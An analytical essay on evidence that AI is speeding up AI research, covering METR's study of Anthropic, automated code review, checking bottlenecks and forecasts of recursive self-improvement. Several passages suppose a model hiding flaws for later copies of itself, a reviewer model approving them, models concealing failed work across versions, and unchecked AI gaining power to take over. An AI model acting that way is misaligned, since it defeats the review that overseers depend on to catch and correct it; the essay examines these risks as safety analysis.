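METR publicly relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settles on about twice the old rate, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

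Whether the line became steeper or jumped once also matters, because a jump adds to progress only once. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. Adding the latest unreleased models makes that hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The continuing acceleration would then be smaller than METR's figure.

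METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, that would mean it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's reasons for giving AI the credit.

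The study had other limits. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this gives much reason to think the estimate is biased in a particular direction.

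The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check, so one would expect progress to speed up there first. The acceleration is more evidence that a system can improve without a proof of each change, but it doesn't show what happens where nobody can reliably measure success. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also doubts how far the result applies to more complicated work, though he considers the central finding significant. METR itself found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although some researchers described "signs of life".

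### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic had published its own account five months earlier, in the June essay that said Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared program). According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the essay and also reported that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

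Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily produce eight times as much progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what the figure might imply, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. An engineer might once have spent half the day coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. If more code can easily make up for less of the other work, the engineer will now spend nearly the whole day coding, and will need to write only about 4.2 times as much code per hour to produce eight times as much in total.

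If code is of little use without the other work, the engineer will spend less time coding and more time on everything else. Writing eight times the code in about a third of the old coding time would require coding to become at least 23 times as fast. On Kwa's assumptions, overall productivity in this case rises 2.75 times. The same eightfold increase in code is thus consistent with very different changes in how people work, and some of the extra code may be code that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

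Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complaining that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train" on recursive self-improvement. METR's study partly answers his complaint, because METR measured what the models could do rather than how much code they wrote.

### When Claude reviews Claude

Human reviewers can't keep up when an engineer produces eight times as much code, and Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change at the company. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

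The reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs that Anthropic's other checks missed at the time. But if bugs are as common per line as before and the older checks miss the same share, eight times as much code means eight times as many missed bugs. Catching a third of them still leaves more than five times the old number. To keep that number from rising, Anthropic would need Claude to write cleaner code than its engineers did, or would need better checks elsewhere.

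The analysis also leaves out bugs that never caused an incident anyone noticed, such as a flaw in training code that only makes the next model slightly worse. The catch rate doesn't measure how many good changes the reviewer would have rejected.

A model that checks another model's work may share its blind spots. If Claude introduces a bug in one change in 100, and a reviewer independently misses one bug in ten, one change in 1,000 gets through with a bug. But if half of the bugs are of a kind that neither Claude nor the reviewer can recognise, all of those get through, and the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000. Knight and Leveson found this kind of overlap among programs written by different people. The overlap is probably greater between two copies of one model, and Anthropic's retrospective figure may not reflect it, since people wrote much more of the older code.

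A company can measure the overlap by planting known bugs in Claude's code and counting how many the reviewer finds. It can also use a reviewer from another model family, though Jain's small experiment suggests that a less capable reviewer may do more harm than good. Ordinary tests and proofs partly avoid the problem because they don't depend on a model spotting the mistake by reading the code. None of these would be enough if a model deliberately hid flaws for later copies of itself to exploit, since the reviewer might recognise a flaw and approve it anyway.

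InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for the team that makes Claude Code. The team says nobody has a complete mental picture of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Repeated review is useful if each round finds a real flaw and the author fixes it. But if the author keeps resubmitting the change without fixing the flaw, a reviewer may eventually miss it. A reviewer with a 5% chance of overlooking a particular flaw in each round has a 92% chance of overlooking it at least once in fifty rounds. A team can guard against this by requiring several clean reviews instead of one.

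Public code shows a similar shift away from human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the period, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use.

The number of comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of the drop may be harmless, because an automated reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. The researchers could identify AI use only where it left a trace, so some of the other changes probably contain AI-written code too. Still, people may be reading much less closely, even with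 a review rate of 80%.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Interviews suggested that a growing volume of changes leads developers to adopt AI review, rather than the other way round. Most of the developers (89%) also check whether the AI's comments are valid, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

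### Choosing the next experiment

Code reviewers check whether a change does what its author intended, but research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed with the one a human researcher had taken. The model's proposal was better in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone wrong, and in about 20% of cases where the researcher had done well.

The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anybody looks good beside a person whose decision is known to have turned out badly, just as an ordinary chess player would often improve on a grandmaster's worst moves. The overall result depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so in a fraction g of cases, the model's proposal is better in

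0.64g + 0.20(1 − g)

of all cases. If researchers go astray one time in ten, this is about 24%. It reaches 50% only if they go astray more than two-thirds of the time.

The model could still be useful as a second opinion. A researcher who looks at its proposal before spending a week on an experiment may notice a mistake in time. This works only if the researcher can tell whether the model's proposal is better than their own without knowing how either will turn out. A company that replaced its researchers' choices with the model's would lose more good decisions than it gained, unless bad decisions are very common or matter much more than good ones.

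### Changes merged and software released

Companies that don't build AI models provide some independent evidence on whether checking holds back AI-assisted work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer per month. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, and no employee of the company took part in the analysis.

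The company reached its target in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, because early adopters were already far more productive than non-users. They adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest controls. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes.

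The changes became larger, so people didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in older code. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments.

The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. This is fairly good evidence that AI-written code wasn't much worse in ways that people soon noticed. But because the number of changes doubled, the number of undone changes doubled too. The share also excludes faults that nobody found, and people were checking less closely. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes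 without comment. The company's measure of success included the faster output but didn't account for this weaker review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where users can get the software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers and tracked what happened as they adopted AI. The gain in commits, the individual changes a programmer saves, grew with each kind of tool:

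| Tools adopted | Cumulative gain in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| And agents that work alongside the programmer | 140% |
| And agents that work on their own | 180% |

According to MIT Sloan, the 180% gain in coding led to only about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

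The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different stages. He and colleagues counted merged changes and did not count releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which people's work limits what faster coding can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with equal weights, let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, each 1 at the start. Output is then

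(½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8, in line with the 180% gain, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. These weights are only illustrative, but they show how a large gain in coding can lead to a small gain in finished software.

The estimate doesn't identify which human work is scarce. One obvious candidate is review, which probably limits output mainly where people insist on doing it properly. The company that He and colleagues studied merged twice as many changes without hiring people to read them. Its reviewers read less or left the work to machines. A company that refused to do this would probably have merged fewer changes.

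Other explanations also fit the figures. A team that releases monthly may put more into each version without releasing more often. Many of the extra commits may belong to experiments that nobody meant to release. Somebody also has to decide what is worth building and find people who want it. Faster review wouldn't raise the flat usage of apps, because users have only so much time. To separate these causes, researchers could study companies that introduced automated review at different times, as He and colleagues did with coding tools, and check whether releases rose afterwards.

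AI research depends less on outside customers, since a company can use a better training method as soon as it works. The scarce input may be computing power for experiments. Cotra offers a rough calculation of what METR's result implies about this. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company gets no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, a factor of four to nine.

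Cotra raises this to about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on guesses about how much each input matters, and He and colleagues cite studies of earlier coding tools in which developers felt more productive but researchers measured little or no effect.

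## How checking enters forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Cotra's calculation treats research labour as a single quantity. Part of that labour is checking, such as reading code, repeating experiments and deciding which results to trust. Limits on checking could slow a self-improvement loop, send it in the wrong direction, or let dangers go undetected, but forecasts of recursive self-improvement often deal only with speed. Suppose a company uses its coding model to help train the next one. If every change to the training software waits a week for a reviewer, the next model arrives late. If reviewers look only at test scores, the model may arrive on time but write programs that pass tests and fail in use. Or it may be better at everything customers want but also more likely to hide its mistakes, without anyone noticing.

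### How far slow checking can hold back a loop

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose checking takes 20% of the effort and AI speeds up only the other 80%, so that f is 0.8. If that part becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If it becomes 100 times as fast, the figure is 4.8. It can never exceed five, because a project that used to take 100 days still needs 20 days of checking.

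If checking becomes four times as fast, the 20 days shrink to five and the ceiling rises from five to 20. If the rest of the work is ten times as fast, the project then takes 13 days, which is 7.7 times as fast as it was originally. A forecaster who relies on a fixed ceiling therefore has to explain why checking won't speed up as well.

In its June essay, Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became a bottleneck. Its automated reviewer is an attempt to ease that bottleneck. The company reports a similar problem outside engineering, where its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

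The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. A company can also run many checks at the same time, but this works less well when one experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new ideas also have to be developed in sequence, so adding more AI agents doesn't produce them sooner. But a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's worth of that thinking in under four days. It could also speed up checks that consist of thinking, such as reading a proof, but not a clinical trial.

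A company can also check less. If a team reads only a quarter of its changes, it cuts 20 days of checking to five, and the ceiling rises to twenty, just as if its reviewers worked four times as fast. Many more mistakes will get through, but the two cases would look the same in a forecast of speed alone. The software company that He and colleagues studied partly moved toward checking less when its reviewers began approving more changes without comment.

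### How accepted mistakes add up

If 1% of the changes that pass a check are bad, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 accepted changes are all good is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If faster checking raises the share of bad changes to 2%, the chance falls to about 13%.

When good proposals are rare, the share of accepted changes that are bad can be much higher than the gate's false acceptance rate. If one proposal in ten is good, and the gate accepts 60% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones, 13% of the accepted changes are bad. The chance that 100 accepted changes are all good is less than one in a million.

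In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the techniques developers use to align their models. A technique that is 99.9% accurate becomes about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500.

These calculations give the chance that no mistake ever gets in, which matters most if nobody can correct one later. Suppose instead that after every accepted change, a routine recheck has a 20% chance of finding and removing each bad change still in the system. A bad change then lasts about five rounds on average. If one accepted change in 100 is bad, the system contains 0.05 bad changes on average, so it is free of them about 95% of the time. This holds after 100 changes and after 10,000, although after 10,000 some bad changes will almost certainly have been accepted and later removed.

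Correction works this well only if people can recognise the flaw later and undo it before it does lasting harm. Undoing it may be expensive if the company has to retrain several later models that learned from the flawed one. The flaw must also not weaken the recheck. If a bad change makes the system a more lenient reviewer, so that the chance of catching each remaining mistake falls from 20% to 1%, the average number of bad changes in the system rises from 0.05 to 1.

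Anthropic thinks alignment could improve or worsen as AI models build their successors. Well-aligned models with good research judgement might find better ways to align the models they build, or halt development if they can't. But the rare misalignment in today's models might also become more common and harder to understand.

### The fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

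METR's study of Anthropic was the group's most important evidence. They calculate from it that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The table gives the dates from five of the group's methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
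| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods use much of the same data from Anthropic, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The last date moves later if the runs must also match an estimate of AI's contribution in May.

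All five methods extend a trend in speed, ability or automation. They account for checking only indirectly. If slow review held Anthropic back in October, for example, METR's figure already includes the delay. This is reasonable for a forecast a few months ahead, but checking can come to take up a larger share of a project's time. If it takes 20% now and everything else becomes ten times as fast, it will take 71%. A trend measured before that point could make later progress look easier than it will be.

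The group's record doesn't settle how far to trust its forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. But if METR is right, AI's contribution to research speed is now five months ahead of that scenario. The group's August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had relied on measures such as coding speed and company revenue, and changed its forecasts only slightly.

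Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's figures leads to superintelligence within a year. She compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Inside the bubble they do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, so checking speeds up too.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain would be impossible if checking used to take 20% of researchers' time and hadn't sped up. If the tenfold figure is right, Anthropic's researchers must now check faster, check less, or have originally spent at most a tenth of their time on checking. These possibilities have very different consequences for safety, and the speed figure alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

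Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the gain in labour is nearly that large. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. He cites a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times on the same assumptions. That figure understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it casts doubt on Anthropic's informal reports of twelvefold gains.

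Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. Citing a model by Ryan Greenblatt, he estimates that twice the usual trend in experimental computing power could make progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. This explanation is plausible because a company has good reason to give more computing power to researchers who have become more productive.

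In May, Clark estimated a 30% chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor without people by the end of 2027, and an over 60% chance by the end of 2028. He relies on public evidence, much of it from automatically scored benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. AI did less well at retraining small models, where the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by AI companies' own researchers.

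Clark argues that AI research mostly consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so a system could improve itself without brilliant ideas. He describes checking as a source of delay that AI is removing, because it increasingly writes the tests and checks the code. He also describes it as a safety concern, because small errors in alignment could compound over many generations. He treats this compounding as a danger of automated research, not as a reason to expect such research later. This is consistent, because a model can be good at building its successor even if the successor is badly aligned.

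The step from automated research to an explosion needs a further argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first stage and slightly strengthen the other two, but that the question "could still go either way", partly because experiments may run short of computing power.

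Poor checking could weaken the first of these stages, because ideas that nobody can evaluate add little useful labour, and a model whose scores have risen more than its ability will be a worse researcher than expected. Davidson notes that METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. But as Mowshowitz also points out, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how carefully METR examined checking.

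### The arguments for slower progress

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that models will become central to building their successors, but that friction will use up part of each gain. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He writes that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and keep a model good at everything else. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During his PhD, researchers had high hopes for software that would design models automatically, but it never changed his job.

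Lambert also doubts that companies can use very large numbers of agents. A researcher benefits from three or four, some people can get more out of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. The agents tend to have similar ideas, and people will still decide which experiments get expensive computing power.

Clark notes that agents can already direct other agents, so a person doesn't have to think of every task. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained a stronger model also required improvement on several benchmarks at once, though it covered far fewer qualities than a general model needs. METR's estimate of faster progress also counts against Lambert's forecast of linear progress, unless most of the increase was a single jump. His point about narrow scores is harder to answer, because METR measured progress with benchmarks. If agents raise scores faster than usefulness, that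 measure will overstate progress.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, reaches a sceptical conclusion without relying much on checking. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to another r times as large, and the gains never die out if r is 1 or more. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the total gain would be only 11–25% larger than the original improvement.

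Naam's main reason is diminishing returns. As easy ideas run out, keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources. In September, he also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November study weakens that part of his case, though a doubling of speed isn't yet runaway acceleration. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

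A perfect gate wouldn't solve Naam's problem, because it can't accept good ideas that nobody has proposed. But if he is right, checking will also become harder, because when good proposals are rarer, a larger share of the changes that an imperfect gate accepts will be bad.

Catalini gives checking the largest role. He compares ambitious ideas that combine distant fields to lottery tickets, which are worth little unless somebody can find the winners. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is worth $1 million and the rest are worth nothing. If checking an idea costs $100, a company can test all 1,000 for $100,000 and make a large profit. If each check costs $2,000, the search costs $2 million and isn't worth doing, however cheaply AI produces the ideas. Catalini therefore expects the loop to stop in fields such as business strategy, where feedback is slow and costly.

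His best example of fast checking is a geometry problem that Erdős posed in 1946. An OpenAI model disproved the expected answer using methods from a distant branch of mathematics, and mathematicians could build on the result because they could check the proof.

Catalini counts AI research among the fields where checking is easy, so his argument doesn't imply that AI will soon stop improving itself. If he is right, self-improvement could proceed quickly in AI research and stall elsewhere. But he probably overstates how easy AI research is to check. A computer can measure whether training code runs faster, but Kirgis and colleagues' experiment still needed human scientists to judge open-ended papers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it possible that self-improvement will fizzle out because developers can't expand feedback and evaluation fast enough without losing quality.

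Two METR researchers who studied the economics of self-improvement with seven other economists are less inclined to expect this. In a METR note (2026), they list bottlenecks that could make the acceleration fade, but they find none overwhelming and can't rule out rapid acceleration.

### Whether checking and learning can speed up

The most direct reply to Catalini is that AI may automate the checking too. It already reviews code, and better models should find more mistakes. Catalini makes an exception for simulation. If a computer could accurately model how customers respond to a new product, a company could test its strategy in an afternoon. But someone would first have to compare the simulation with what real customers do, and a system that optimised its plans against the simulation would tend to exploit the simulation's errors.

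Automated judges of research have a similar problem. To test whether a judge can recognise an important result, people need results whose importance they already know, which may take years to learn. Chen, Wang and Qu therefore advise forecasters to watch whether AI systems become reliable judges of open-ended research, rather than benchmark scores. They regard people as the "verification layer of last resort" until then.

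AI may also learn general skills from tasks that are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both sides of this argument. Davidson expects AI to develop a much more efficient way of learning from digital tasks, and then to need only a little real-world data for each new field. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed, so learning this efficiently is possible.

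Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, replies that the necessary data often doesn't exist. Much of what experts know is unwritten, and some of the data would have to come from studies that nobody has run. Reed thinks that even if every worker at a chip factory wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, says that a shortage of experts already limits this work. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours, but self-driving cars took decades to develop.

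The teenager is evidence that a better learning method is possible, but not that AI companies will find one soon. Driverless cars show that learning in the physical world can be slow, but safety rules and public roads caused much of the delay, and these matter less for software research. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and one of the sceptics the article quotes, thought AI would need enormous amounts of expert data in every field. By November, he expected superintelligence by 2030, as he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A data shortage that delays progress by a few years would be compatible with that date but not with the fastest forecasts for 2027.

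This disagreement affects how much METR's study can show. As Tadepalli points out, the study is evidence about how fast AI is taking over AI research. It provides little evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at law, medicine or management, where success is harder to measure.

Some feedback can't be hurried. The *Transformer* article notes that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and Anthropic's essay makes the same point about a drug's effects over decades of use. An AI might choose better drugs to test or find early signs that predict the long-term result, but people would still have to wait to confirm those predictions. The wait limits how quickly AI can transform medicine, but it need not delay a loop in which AI improves software.

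### From speed to safety

Self-improvement that can't be verified may still happen, because developers may go ahead without verifying it. Slow checks limit a company's overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, only if the company insists on doing them. A competitor that skips them may move faster, at least until its mistakes slow it down. A system can also improve itself when the test for accepting changes makes errors, as long as the accepted changes do more good than harm. It can gain a great deal on checkable tasks such as programming even if nobody can tell whether its business advice is any good.

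A more defensible version of this claim is that AI won't reliably improve at things nobody can measure. That is a prediction about which abilities will improve, and it gives no reason to expect recursive self-improvement to stop.

Continued progress is little evidence that the new models are safe. Suppose a company accepts 100 changes to its model because each raises a benchmark score, and one of them also makes the model more likely to conceal failed work. The score keeps rising, and so does the estimated rate of progress. A flaw that made the model worse at programming would probably lower the score, and the company would want to fix it for commercial reasons. The tendency to conceal failed work could pass from one version to the next without slowing self-improvement, and frequent updates would leave less time to notice it in any one version.

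In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that checking everything AI systems do slows progress, but that relying on their work without enough checking could give them the power to take over. She wants developers to combine alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and controls on what AI can do, until they have good reason to rely on its output. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they treat their forecast of fast progress as a reason to pause or slow development.

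A forecast of slow self-improvement isn't very reassuring either. Smith (2026) doubts that AI safety debates should centre on whether an explosion is coming (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). Mythos 5 harmed outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise in July, when people still directed Anthropic's research. Even if Lambert and Naam are right about the pace, a dangerous flaw could appear in a model that people built in the ordinary way.
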